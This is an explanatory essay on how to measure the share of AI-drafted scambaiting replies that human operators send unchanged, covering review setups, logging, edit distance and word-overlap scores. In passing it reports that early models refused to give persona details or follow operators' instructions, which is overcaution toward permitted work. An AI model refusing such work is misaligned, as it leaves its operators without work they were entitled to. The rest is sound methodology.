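# Measuring How Often Human Operators Accept AI-Drafted Replies in Adversarial Conversations

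## How operators and language models share an adversarial conversation

Scambaiting is the practice of posing as a victim to waste fraudsters' time or learn which accounts they use. People did it by hand for years, and around 2022 researchers and companies began using language models to write the replies. In one common arrangement, the model drafts a reply, and a human operator reviews it and decides what to send. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a five-month deployment against real email fraudsters. During the weeks when operators were free to edit, they sent about 69 percent of the drafts unchanged. The share of reviewed drafts that operators send unchanged is the acceptance rate, which often serves as a measure of how good the model is.

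The following exchange is fictional, though the draft borrows phrases that recur in that deployment. A fraudster has been emailing people about a grant they can claim for a $450 fee. He is the adversary, the party whose aims oppose the operator's and who may end the conversation or change tactics if he grows suspicious. The defending side finds his address in a trap mailbox and writes to him as Margaret, a retired school secretary who does not exist. Margaret says she got his email and asks whether the grant is still open. This is the opening message, the first one the defending side sends, before the adversary has answered. He replies the same afternoon that the grant is open, that he is delighted for her, and that the fee must reach him by Friday.

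Software now passes the thread to a language model, with an instruction to reply as the victim. The model's draft appears in a text box under the fraudster's message: "Thank you for your prompt response. Could you please provide the bank account details where I should send the fee?" The operator doubts that the victim, a flustered retired secretary, would thank anyone for a prompt response. She changes the first sentence to "Oh good, I thought I'd missed it", keeps the request for the account details, and sends the message.

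The fraudster may reply with a name, a bank and an account number, or he may never write again. If he sends an account number, the account probably belongs to a mule, someone he recruited to pass stolen money along, and the operator can report it to the bank.

Either way, this is an answered conversation, meaning that the adversary replied at least once (Siadati and colleagues call it a "matured engagement"). The draft also lowers the acceptance rate in both cases, because the operator changed a phrase. Only the ending with the account number is a task success, meaning that the conversation achieved its purpose, regardless of how well the replies read. An operator can therefore edit a draft in a conversation that succeeds, or accept one unchanged and have the fraudster leave after reading it.

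### What the adversary keeps to himself

A help desk customer will usually say when an answer was useless, but a fraudster who has doubts about Margaret gains nothing by mentioning them.

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model a scammer's position as a game in which he cannot tell whether his target is a real victim or a baiter. If he drops a real victim, he loses a payment, and if he trusts a baiter, he reveals an account that the bank may then shut. He therefore screens his targets in stages. He builds trust, then tells the cover story, then asks for money, and he moves to the next stage only when he is confident enough in the target. He gives the account details last.

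In the model the fraudster revises his confidence after every message by Bayes' rule. Call his confidence that he has a real victim *p*. Let *V* be the probability that a real victim would have written a message with that tone, and *B* the probability that a baiter would have. His new confidence is

*p* × *V* / (*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *B*).

In the baseline version of the model, three targets in ten are baiters, so the scammer starts with a 0.70 probability that his target is a real victim. Suppose, for illustration, that a stiff phrase like "prompt response" is twice as likely to come from a baiter as from a victim. One such phrase lowers his estimate to 0.54, and a second lowers it to 0.37. He may well have answered both messages politely. If he quits after a third, harmless message, the record will show that message as the one that made him quit.

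The baiting side can base its next move on the stage of the conversation and on what the fraudster last did, but it cannot see his confidence. The outcome also depends on how many of the fraudster's other targets are baiters. When Satyam and colleagues raised the share of baiters among the simulated fraudster's targets from 5 to 80 percent, the share of baiting conversations that exposed an account fell from 39.4 to 3.5 percent, because he started out warier and left sooner. An operation's success could therefore drop because other people had taken up scambaiting, even if its replies were as good as before. These results come from simulations only loosely calibrated to the five-month deployment, and real fraudsters may be less calculating than the simulated one.

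Fraudsters do screen their targets, though. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) found that most of the conversations in their deployment contained questions testing whether the target was real, and that the fraudster asked for a selfie in one out of five.

Silence is hard to interpret. A writer for Which? rang a fake printer-support line and kept "John" busy for more than twenty minutes, mostly by hunting for glasses and reading out access numbers that did not work. John blamed a technical fault, promised to call back in half an hour, and never did. The writer could not tell whether John had seen through the act, but thought it more likely that the act had been a little too convincing and he had given up on a hopeless customer. Some silences are unrelated to the act. In the five-month deployment, about half of the addresses that never answered an opening message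 were already dead when it was sent.

The fraudsters in that deployment who gave up an account also took a long time to do so, with an average of 7.4 days and a median of 3.3.

### Why acceptance gets counted

Acceptance has none of these problems. The operator has to decide about each draft anyway, so measuring acceptance takes no extra effort. Software compares the draft the model put in the text box with the message the operator sent. The result is available for every draft as soon as the operator presses send, and the adversary does not control it.

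In the 34 days when operators could edit, Siadati and colleagues count 2,760 drafts, while about 134 conversations from that period exposed an account. That is roughly twenty operator decisions for each success. A team comparing two versions of a prompt could therefore find a usable difference in acceptance within days, but might wait months to collect enough bank accounts for a comparison.

Operators judge each draft before the fraudster has read it. When Margaret's operator struck out "prompt response", she was predicting how the fraudster would react to the phrase. An acceptance rate combines thousands of such predictions but doesn't measure whether they were correct.

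### From recordings to drafts

Early automated scambaiters produced no drafts for an operator to accept, so they had no acceptance rate. The best known is Lenny, a set of recordings in the voice of an old man, to which people can forward unwanted calls. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) describe how it works in *Using chatbots against voice spam*. The program plays 16 recorded turns in a fixed order, starting each one after the caller has been silent for 1.55 seconds. When it reaches the end, it repeats from the fifth turn until the call ends. It understands nothing the caller says. Even so, the 487 calls published by the service's owner lasted 9 minutes 43 seconds on average, and callers clearly recognised a bot in only 5 percent of the recordings studied. These figures overstate Lenny's performance because the owner chose which calls to publish. In the server's full log of 19,402 calls,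 78 percent ended within two minutes, many of them because of forwarding errors.

Netsafe (2017), a New Zealand online-safety organisation, launched an email version called Re:scam. When somebody forwarded it a scam email, Re:scam took over the correspondence and replied from fixed templates. Netsafe's *Cat and mouse game aims to trick scammers* (2024), which announced a new AI version, reports that the original sent more than a million emails and used up over five years of fraudsters' time. Both systems were meant to waste scammers' time, which is easy to measure. Lenny's server had the length of each call as soon as the caller hung up.

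Language models were first used with the same aim. *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) applied general text-generating models to consuming fraudsters' resources. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on real fraudsters, using a mail server that randomly assigned conversations to different ways of replying. But a model that follows the thread can also ask for the account number at the right moment, which Lenny cannot do. When the account number is the goal, success depends on whether the fraudster reveals it rather than on how many minutes the conversation lasts. The answer may take a week, and one clumsy sentence can lose it. That is a good reason to keep a person involved. In *Anansi*, for example, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) monitor their model's conversations with job scammers and have a human step in when a reply could look suspicious or artificial.

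Other operators let the software reply on its own. Apate, an Australian company, runs bots that answer fraudsters' calls and messages. Infobae's *Empresa crea 350.000 bots de inteligencia artificial para engañar a estafadores* (2026) puts their number at 350,000. According to company figures in Gulf News' *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, the bots have held 2.5 million conversations and used up 17 years of fraudsters' time. An operation where nobody reviews replies before they go out can count hours and bank accounts, but it has no acceptance rate.

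### The same arrangement elsewhere

People also review suggested replies in conversations that are heated but not fraudulent. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, built a tool for campaigners who answer anti-Muslim posts. It offered four possible answers to each post, and the campaigner could copy one, edit it, delete it or write something new. In a trial with 112 operators in three countries, the time they needed to produce an answer fell significantly. The suggestions came from a database of answers that campaigners had written earlier, so the trial shows how people work with suggestions but provides little evidence about the quality of a language model's drafts.

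*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired people who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, when one person wrote a message, GPT-3 offered three more considerate wordings, which the writer could send, edit or ignore. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The researchers based their results on a survey afterwards, which asked both sides whether they had felt understood and how far they respected their opponents. Respect for opponents rose most clearly among the writers' partners, who had never seen a suggestion, and the acceptance rate could not have measured that effect.

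In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) gave suggestions to 711 participants in political group chats, many of whom used few or none. Discussions still became more positive with the version of the assistant that took the other members' views into account. A few adopted messages can apparently change the tone of a small group's discussion. Participants in both experiments disagreed with one another but had no secret to protect, so I would not use either experiment to predict what a fraudster will do. Both do establish that how often people use suggestions can differ from how much the suggestions affect a conversation, even among people who answer surveys honestly.

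### Three questions behind one number

Operators accepted 69 percent of drafts, which suggests that drafting saves work, because an operator who changes nothing doesn't have to type. But she may have read the draft three times before sending it. To test this directly, Chung and colleagues measured how long operators took.

As a measure of whether the messages are good, the acceptance rate reflects only the operator's opinion. Her opinion is useful because she has read many of these conversations, though the fraudster's would be more useful if it were available.

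The operation counts as successful if it yields a bank account, regardless of whether the operator approved each sentence.

Siadati and colleagues introduce the acceptance rate as a measure of the quality of the model's messages and their usability for operators. They also call acceptance patterns a "strong proxy for conversational success". Supporting that claim requires data on both acceptance and conversational success, to show that they move together.

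## Setting up the review: what operators see, may do and must record

The 69 percent acceptance rate came from operators who saw one draft at a time and could edit it. If they had chosen from five drafts, or stepped in only when something looked wrong, the same model would have had a different rate. The review setup determines, for example, whether the draft thanking the grant fraudster for his "prompt response" counts as accepted.

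| Review | What the operator does | What the software counts |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no editing | Sends it, because it is harmless | Accepted |
| One draft, editing allowed | Rewrites the first sentence | Not accepted |
| Five drafts to choose from | Picks another one, which begins "Oh good" | Accepted |
| Stepping in only when needed | Is reading a different thread when it goes out | Accepted, if silence counts |

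### One draft in a text box

In the deployment that Siadati and colleagues studied, acceptance had a fairly clear meaning during the 34 days when operators could edit drafts. The operator saw a single draft and left it unchanged, although she could have edited it with a few keystrokes.

For the other 120 days the system ran in a mode called "LLM-only". Despite the name, an operator still reviewed every message for safety before it went out, but could not edit it. Margaret's operator would have had to send "prompt response" unchanged or hold back a harmless message. Every message sent in this mode matches its draft, so an acceptance rate calculated from sent messages would be 100 percent however clumsy the drafts were. The share of drafts that operators refused to send would be informative, but Siadati and colleagues do not report it.

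Operators could not change the opening message, even in the weeks when editing was allowed, so it should not count as approved. They sometimes wrote replies by hand, mostly in high-stakes or ambiguous exchanges. A handwritten reply should count as a rejection if the operator had been shown a draft.

### Several drafts to choose from

CHATTERBOX, which Spokoyny and colleagues built at UC San Diego, gives operators more options. An operator can choose or edit one of several ranked drafts, ask for a new set, or write her own reply. The opening greeting comes from a short list of stock phrases, such as "Hi, nice to meet you", rather than from the model.

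Early on, the team made up for weak models with candidate selection, generating several replies each time and having a person pick the best. The models often refused to give out a persona's personal details or to do what the fraudster asked, and they wrote long, unnatural messages. LLaMA-3 models tended to produce streams of emoticons. Some fraudsters asked whether they were talking to an AI. Candidate selection helped but "did not scale", and later models followed the instructions better. With several drafts to choose from, an acceptance rate from the early period could have looked high even if most of the drafts were unusable.

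If an operator would send half of a model's drafts unchanged and sees one draft per message, the acceptance rate is 50 percent. If she sees five drafts, and each is usable independently of the others, she has nothing to send only when all five fail. The probability of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the acceptance rate rises to about 97 percent with no change to the model.

Real candidates resemble one another because the same model writes them from the same thread, so the gain from showing more of them is smaller than it would be if they were independent. The best measurement comes from ordinary email writing, with no adversary. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021) describes an experiment in which 156 people wrote emails with one, three or six phrase suggestions on screen, all from the same model. They took and kept a suggestion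 from 10 percent of the lists with one entry, 15 percent of those with three and 19 percent of those with six. The rate nearly doubled between one suggestion and six, but six independent suggestions would have raised it to about 47 percent.

The writers also modified fewer of the suggestions they had accepted, 18 percent with six on screen compared with 26 percent with one. But they were slower with six. Choosing a suggestion took 5.5 seconds instead of 2.4, and the whole email took 247 seconds instead of 188, so a team that takes acceptance as a sign of saved labour would have misread both results.

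Acceptance also varied with the order of the suggestions. With six on screen, writers picked the top one 5.8 percent of the time and each of the bottom two 1.6 percent. The better suggestions may have come first, or writers may have stopped reading before the end of the list. Either way, changing the ranking could shift the acceptance rate, so the records need to include the order.

A button for requesting new drafts has a similar effect. An operator who rejects four drafts and sends the fifth has accepted one in five, but software that keeps only the latest draft will record one acceptance and no rejections.

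### Replies that nobody reads first

In CHATTERBOX, an operator must approve the first ten interactions with each new person. After that, a conversation can run automatically. The software calls the operator back after every ten further messages from the fraudster, or sooner if the fraudster asks for a selfie or wants to move to another platform.

Fraudsters in that deployment wrote about two messages for each reply they got, so roughly five replies go out between routine checks. Suppose the system sends 100 replies in this mode, and the operator reviews 20 and changes 6. She has accepted 14 of the 20, or 70 percent. If the software also counts the 80 unread replies as accepted, the rate becomes 94 percent.

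The 70 percent figure also comes from replies that are not typical. The first ten interactions are mostly small talk, while the requests that trigger an early check are some of the hardest to answer. An operation whose fraudsters ask for a lot of selfies could therefore show a lower acceptance rate than another operation using the same model.

Anansi, Pitumpe and Rahmati's system for talking to job scammers, has no accept button. Each conversation begins with a prepared message, and people then step in only when one of the model's replies looks wrong. Counting every reply they left alone as accepted could overstate the acceptance rate, because monitors also leave replies alone when they are busy with other conversations, and 1,901 fraudsters answered Anansi over ten months. An operation like this can instead report the number of interventions per hundred replies, along with an estimate of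 how many replies people read. The estimate is needed because interventions can fall either when the model improves or when tired monitors miss more errors.

Operators may drift towards this arrangement by themselves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of how people supervise a coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. A count of approved steps would miss most of these users' supervision, so scambaiting software should also log interruptions, even though the task is different.

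### Stopping harmful messages and improving weak ones

Operators have to stop messages that would do harm or are based on a mistake. They also improve messages that are harmless but weak. Some operations need only the first of these jobs.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, had a model pose as a customer to people selling illicit video chats on Telegram. They read every message before it went out, to avoid unnecessary harm to anyone who might be a real person. This was slow and limited the scale of the experiment, which reached 53 sellers. An acceptance rate from this review would mainly have measured how often the model's messages were harmless, since the reviewers had no reason to stop a reply for being dull.

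The hardest case for a scambaiter is a correspondent who isn't a fraudster. For example, Margaret's opening message might reach a dentist whose address the fraudster had forged. The dentist replies that he has never offered anyone a grant. The model, still instructed to reply as the victim, drafts a warm, in-character request for his account details. Even if the wording needs no edits, the operator must not send the draft and should end the conversation.

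CHATTERBOX lowers this risk by waiting for people to write first. During the first ten interactions, operators drop anyone whose messages do not clearly look like a scam. Anansi contacts phone numbers itself and takes nearly all of them from public reports, so it depends more on those reports being right.

If operators can only accept a draft or change it, the software records the change in the dentist example the same way as a corrected comma. Harmful drafts are also too rare to affect the acceptance rate much. If they rose from 2 to 10 per thousand and operators caught every one, the rate would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which a slightly better prompt could easily offset.

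The same confusion occurs outside scambaiting. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles for a person in an automated decision. The corrective roles include fixing errors, adjusting to the situation and countering bias. Others concern resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. Whoever designs a review should decide which of these roles the operator is there to fill before interpreting how often she agrees with the machine.

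The operator needs separate buttons for withholding a harmful or mistaken draft and for ending the conversation. CHATTERBOX has a "Halt" control that permanently closes a conversation. Operators use it when the other party turns out not to be a scammer, when the conversation is no longer productive, and when it has succeeded. Halts therefore can't be used to count the innocent people the system wrote to unless operators also record the reason for each halt.

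One medical chat service keeps the two jobs apart with a single click. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, an assistant that answers patients of the French health insurer Alan. Mo's messages reach the patient immediately, and a doctor must rate each one within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. The last icon hides the message from the patient and requires the doctor to take over. Scambaiters could use the same icons, but they would have to review each message before sending it, because they can't take back an email and a fraudster who sees a chat message disappear will wonder why.

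### A log record for each message

Poor records can make many cases unusable. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) compared drafts with sent replies at the technical help desk of DNV, a company that certifies ships. The researchers started with 13,794 inquiries. Of these, 6,733 lacked either the draft or the reply, in many cases probably because using the drafts was optional. They dropped another 4,647 because the expert had generated more than one draft, and they could not tell which one the reply came from or whether it combined several. After some cleaning, 2,306 cases remained, about a sixth of the total.

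Those losses may also have biased the result. The cases that dropped out were the ones where experts asked for a second draft, and those experts were probably less happy with the first.

A scambaiting operation can avoid this by saving one record per message at the moment the operator decides. For Margaret's first reply it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Conversation 212, first reply after the opening message |
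| Operator | Operator 4 |
| Stage | Fraudster has named a fee but no account |
| Model and prompt version | Model B, victim prompt 7 |
| Type of review | Required before sending, editing allowed |
| Candidates shown | One, with its full text |
| Draft | "Thank you for your prompt response. Could you please provide the bank account details where I should send the fee?" |
| Action | Edited |
| Sent text | "Oh good, I thought I'd missed it. Could you please provide the bank account details where I should send the fee?" |
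| Time spent | 38 seconds |
| Reason for the edit | Out of character |

The action field needs more than two values because an operator may send a draft unchanged, edit it, replace it, ask for new ones, hold it back as harmful or end the conversation. It also needs a value for replies that went out unread, so that nobody later counts them as approved. If the operator sees several candidates, the record should include the full text of each, in the order shown, and mark the one used. Every request for new drafts gets its own record.

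Time spent should be counted only while the thread is open and the operator is active, so that breaks are not mistaken for careful reading. It helps to distinguish an acceptance after two seconds from one after ninety, because the quick one may come from an obviously good draft or from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own judgement.

The version field is needed because prompts and models can change while a system is live. Siadati and colleagues report that prompts changed throughout their five-month study. CHATTERBOX ran on DeepSeek-V3 for the first half of its deployment and Kimi-K2-Instruct for the second. An acceptance rate for the whole period would combine results from both models, and it could rise or fall because one of them handled more of the conversations.

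Some of the people in such a log may be innocent, like the dentist. Spokoyny and colleagues remove names and contact details from their transcripts, and measuring acceptance does not require those details.

### Why the operator changed the draft

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its purpose. Deleting an unnecessary sentence can take as many keystrokes as deleting an invented one, but only the invented one was an error. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) sorted the changes people made to AI-suggested email replies on a phone. On the first screen, where they answered individual parts of the incoming email, they most often removed text (25 times), then added information (11) or changed details (8).

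Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, offer a better way to sort reasons. They studied doctors' edits to 30,000 clinical notes that a model had drafted from conversations with patients. They split each revision into "atomic edits", each covering all the changes a doctor made for a single reason, and sorted these into factual corrections, additions of missing information, style changes and several other types. They estimated that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. The doctor may have seen a test result or had a conversation that was not in that input.

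Adapted to scambaiting, a list of reasons could be this short:

- The message could do harm, or the other party may not be a fraudster.
- It contradicts the thread or the persona's history.
- It overlooks something in the thread.
- It needs information the model never had.
- It is out of character.
- It makes the wrong move, such as asking for the account too early.
- The operator simply prefers another wording.

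Margaret's operator made one change for one reason. If the operator had also corrected the fee from $400 to $450, she would have had to record a second reason.

Operators use the missing-information code when a draft is wrong because the prompt lacked a fact, for example that the fraudster telephoned that morning or that a colleague has already reported his account to the bank. The code keeps the team from counting these errors as model failures. A stronger model would make the same mistake, so the remedy is to add the missing fact to the prompt.

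The code matters even more if the team later trains a model on its operators' edits. Jeong and colleagues tried this on partly synthetic hospital summaries. Training on the raw edits made the model write more unsupported content, but filtering out the unsupported and purely personal edits largely prevented that. A scambaiting model trained on unfiltered edits might learn to mention phone calls that never took place, which a fraudster would notice.

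Software can propose a code by comparing the draft with the sent text. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4o split up the edits and describe the intent behind each one. But the proposed code would depend on a guess about what the operator knew, so she should be able to overrule it.

### A rating form for a sample of drafts

Reason codes cover only the drafts that operators change. When an operator sends one as it is, she may think it excellent or merely good enough, and the log entry is the same. A form with three questions can tell these apart:

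- Is the message safe to send to this person? (Yes or no.)
- Would this persona write it? (Yes, partly or no.)
- Does it move the conversation towards its goal? (Yes, no or too early to tell.)

The stiff draft to the grant fraudster would get "yes", "partly" and "yes". It lowers the acceptance rate, but it was safe and asked for the account, which was most of what the operation wanted. The answers should stay separate, because in a combined score the charm of the message to the dentist would offset its one fatal fault. Alan's doctors fill in a similar form at the end of each conversation, with "dangerous" and "insufficient" advice as different answers, so Lizée and colleagues could report safety and quality separately. Doctors judged none of Mo's 298 conversations dangerous overall and rated 95 percent of them good or excellent.

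Filling in the form for every draft would be a nuisance. In the weeks when they could edit drafts, the operators in the Siadati deployment handled about 81 a day. At 20 seconds per form, rating every draft would take 27 minutes a day, while rating one in ten would take less than three.

The software should pick drafts for rating at random, and only after the operator has acted on them, since she might otherwise read the chosen ones more carefully. She should rate the draft as the model wrote it, not her edited version, and do so before the fraudster answers. Once he has sent his account number, she'll find it hard to give a low rating to the message that obtained it. The form should open as soon as she presses send, because about one in eight of the fraudsters' replies in that deployment came within a minute.

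Operators should also rate every draft they hold back because they think it is harmful, but the team should keep those ratings out of the random sample, or harmful drafts will look more common than they are. The sample should include replies that went out unread, because rating them afterwards is the only way to learn what an operator would have thought of them.

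## Defining acceptance and computing the rate

Once the log holds a record of every decision, the acceptance rate takes one division:

acceptance rate = (drafts sent unedited ÷ drafts reviewed) × 100

Siadati and colleagues define their "Human Acceptance Rate" this way. Two teams with identical logs can get very different rates, because each has to decide what counts as an edit and which drafts count as reviewed.

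### What counts as an edit

An exact comparison counts a draft as not accepted whether the operator deletes one comma or rewrites the whole reply. This undercounts useful drafts, but anyone can repeat the count. A team that also counts lightly edited drafts as accepted has to choose a limit, such as five characters, and a character limit doesn't measure how much the meaning changed.

Software can also record edits that nobody made. An email program may wrap a long line, add a signature or turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. The comparison should ignore these differences, and the team should list them.

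Hospitals have used "acceptance" to mean different things. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, Yan and colleagues counted a draft as accepted if the doctor sent it or edited it, so only outright rejection lowered the rate. In another, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5 percent of the drafts but sent only 2.6 percent with minimal edits or none. Either figure could be reported as the acceptance rate, though the first is almost seven times the second.

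An exact comparison also tends to give longer drafts a lower acceptance rate. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* studied 960 notes that a model drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. Doctors left only 14.9 percent of the notes unedited, yet they changed just 9 percent of the words in the median note. If an operator has a one-in-ten chance of changing any given sentence, she will send a two-sentence email unchanged 81 percent of the time (0.9²), but a twenty-sentence note only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). A scambaiting team's rate is therefore not comparable with one from clinical notes, or even with its own earlier rate if a prompt change has since made the drafts longer.

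### Which drafts count as reviewed

The denominator of the acceptance rate should include drafts that an operator read and discarded without replying, as well as drafts she replaced by asking for another. If the software starts from the sent messages and looks up the draft behind each one, it will miss every draft that was discarded without a reply.

Some drafts fail a format check before an operator sees them. CHATTERBOX, the system that Spokoyny and colleagues built, checks each model response and retries until one has the right format. The failed attempts stay out of the acceptance rate because the operator had no chance to accept or reject them, although the team may want to count them separately.

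The rate also excludes opening messages, and it should exclude any other message whose wording the operator cannot change. For example, when a fraudster asks to continue on WhatsApp, the operator approves the move, but CHATTERBOX introduces the persona there with a template message giving her name and the platform where they met.

Dropped conversations are harder to classify. An operator may decide not to send a good draft because the fraudster has stopped being useful. CHATTERBOX also has an "Ignore" button, which hides a conversation until a waiting period ends or the fraudster writes again. An operator who uses it may review the same draft twice, in which case only her final decision should count.

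The acceptance rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Spokoyny and colleagues limit most of their analysis to conversations with at least ten turns. That is reasonable for studying how lengthy scams unfold, but an acceptance rate computed with the same limit would omit conversations that ended early, including any that ended because of a bad reply.

### Ten drafts and three rates

The log below is invented. It shows ten drafts from one of Margaret's conversations, with acceptance counted in three ways. A dash means the draft is left out of the count.

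| Draft | What the operator did | Sent messages, edits of up to five characters forgiven | Sent messages, exact match | Drafts she could refuse, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved the opening message, which she could not edit | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| 2 | Rewrote the first sentence | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| 3 | Sent it unchanged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
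| 4 | Deleted a comma | Accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| 5 | Asked for another draft | – | – | Not accepted |
| 6 | Sent the new draft unchanged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 7 | Discarded it and wrote her own reply | Not accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| 8 | Sent it unchanged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| 9 | Changed "can" to "cannot" | Accepted | Not accepted | Not accepted |
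| 10 | Read it, then ended the conversation | – | – | Not accepted |
| **Rate** | | **6 of 8, or 75%** | **4 of 8, or 50%** | **3 of 9, or 33%** |

The model and the operator are the same in all three columns. The 75 percent figure includes a draft whose meaning the operator reversed and an opening message she could not change. The 33 percent figure is closest to what most readers will understand by "acceptance rate", since it covers every draft she read and could have refused.

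Whether to count draft 10 is debatable. If the operator ended the conversation for reasons unrelated to the wording, a team could fairly leave that draft out, which gives 3 of 8, or 38 percent. Either choice is defensible as long as the team makes it before seeing the result.

### How much the operator changed

An acceptance rate treats all edited drafts alike. Siadati and colleagues therefore also use the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, to measure how much operators changed the drafts. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the message sent. Correcting a fee from $400 to $450 takes one substitution, so the distance is 1.

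Software finds the distance by filling in a grid. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the draft and the first *j* characters of the sent message. Along the edges the answer is simple: *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, because all *i* characters must go, and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*, because all *j* must be typed. Every other cell takes the smallest of these values:

- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, which deletes a character from the draft;
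- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, which inserts one;
- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if the two characters differ, which keeps or substitutes one.

The last cell gives the distance between the complete texts.

The trouble is that a few characters can matter more than a whole sentence:

| Draft | Message sent | Edit distance | Draft words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can send the fee on Friday. | I cannot send the fee on Friday. | 3 | 6 of 7 |
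| Could you please provide the bank account details where I should send the fee? | Which bank account do I pay the fee into? | At least 37 | 5 of 14 |

The operator turns a promise to pay into a refusal by adding "not". In the longer example, she asks the same question in Margaret's voice, and the edit distance is at least 37 because the new sentence is 37 characters shorter. A team that ranked drafts by edit distance would investigate the harmless rephrasing first.

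Edit distance works better as a measure of effort. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang et al., 2026) compared several measures with the time people spent editing AI suggestions in recorded writing sessions. Edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with editing time, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to edits that take more thought, reached 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, correcting a temperature in a lab report from 273 K to 298 K takes two substitutions, but the writer may have to check the laboratory records to know that it needs correcting.

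Any average edit distance should also be reported with the number of drafts it covers. In the ten-draft log, the operator edited three drafts and sent three others unchanged. Including the unchanged drafts as zeros would halve the average.

### Measuring the words that survive

Word-overlap scores count shared words instead of changed characters. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used them at a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians answered 919 patient messages over 16 weeks. For each message, a clinician could start from the model's draft or a blank reply.

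The researchers used two scores, ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which both compare single words and ignore their order. ROUGE-1, as they applied it, gives the share of the draft's words that reappear in the message sent. BLEU-1 measures precision, the share of words in one text that match the other.

Clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages, or 58 percent. But some may have opened the draft by accident and then deleted nearly all of it, so the researchers set a minimum BLEU-1 score of 0.1, which they describe as a 10 percent word match. About a quarter of the replies, 227, reached that score. Counting clicks on the draft button would have given a rate more than twice as high.

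The two scores differed sharply for the other 302 replies that began as drafts. The median BLEU-1 was 0.01, which suggests that operators kept almost none of the draft text, while the median ROUGE-1 was 0.58, which suggests that they kept more than half.

These scores also don't show whether the operator changed the draft's meaning. In the table above, the message that reverses the draft's meaning keeps 86 percent of the draft's words, while the one that means the same keeps 36 percent. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge that their scores miss synonyms and paraphrases.

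Keeping more of the draft didn't clearly save time either. Clinicians who kept at least 10 percent spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank reply, but they took longer to begin (53 seconds instead of 34), presumably because they had a draft to read. Their total time per message was 153 seconds, compared with 157, and the difference was not statistically significant.

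### Comparing the draft with an expert's own reply

A team can also have an expert answer the message without using the draft, then measure how much the draft differs from that answer. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this at Dartmouth with patients' messages to their doctors.

Their method splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each sentence, a second language model looks for matching content in the draft. If it finds none, the clinician would have to add that sentence. Anything in the draft that matches nothing in the reply is something the clinician would have to delete. This gives two shares:

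- recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains;
- precision, the share of the draft that the clinician would keep.

The final score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a long draft cannot score well just by including everything. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing if additions and deletions take equal effort.

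The score can detect differences in content that word counts would obscure. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug reported constant nausea. The model suggested telling her that the medication might require a change of diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, so the researchers estimate that the models' drafts would cut editing by about a quarter. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. On this measure, the best models' drafts were about as useful as a colleague's, and the scores were low in large part because each expert would have written something different.

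A scambaiting team could use this method without live fraudsters. Operators could write replies to a few hundred old messages, and the team could score every new model against those replies. At least two operators should answer each message, because otherwise the team won't know whether 0.25 is a bad score or the best anyone could expect.

But the score can't replace an acceptance rate, because an operator who would have written "Which account?" may be happy to send a longer question that is already typed. The clinicians in this study never edited the drafts, so the one-quarter figure is only an estimate of how much they would have edited. Tim Burdick, a doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's account that drafts will help substantially only if doctors edit less than 30 percent of the content.

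### An ordered list of reasons to reject

*MindCopilot* takes a different approach and tries to predict whether a writer would accept a suggestion at all. Fang and colleagues start from the idea that people reject suggestions in stages. Some faults are obvious at a glance, and a reader who finds one doesn't go on to consider the style. Their checklist therefore runs in order and usually stops at the first failure:

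1. **Basic faults.** The suggestion repeats what the writer just typed, is in the wrong language or makes no sense after the preceding text.
2. **Form and style.** The format, level of detail, tone or point of view does not fit.
3. **Meaning and intent.** The topic is wrong, a key name or fact is missing or altered, or the suggestion does something the writer did not intend.

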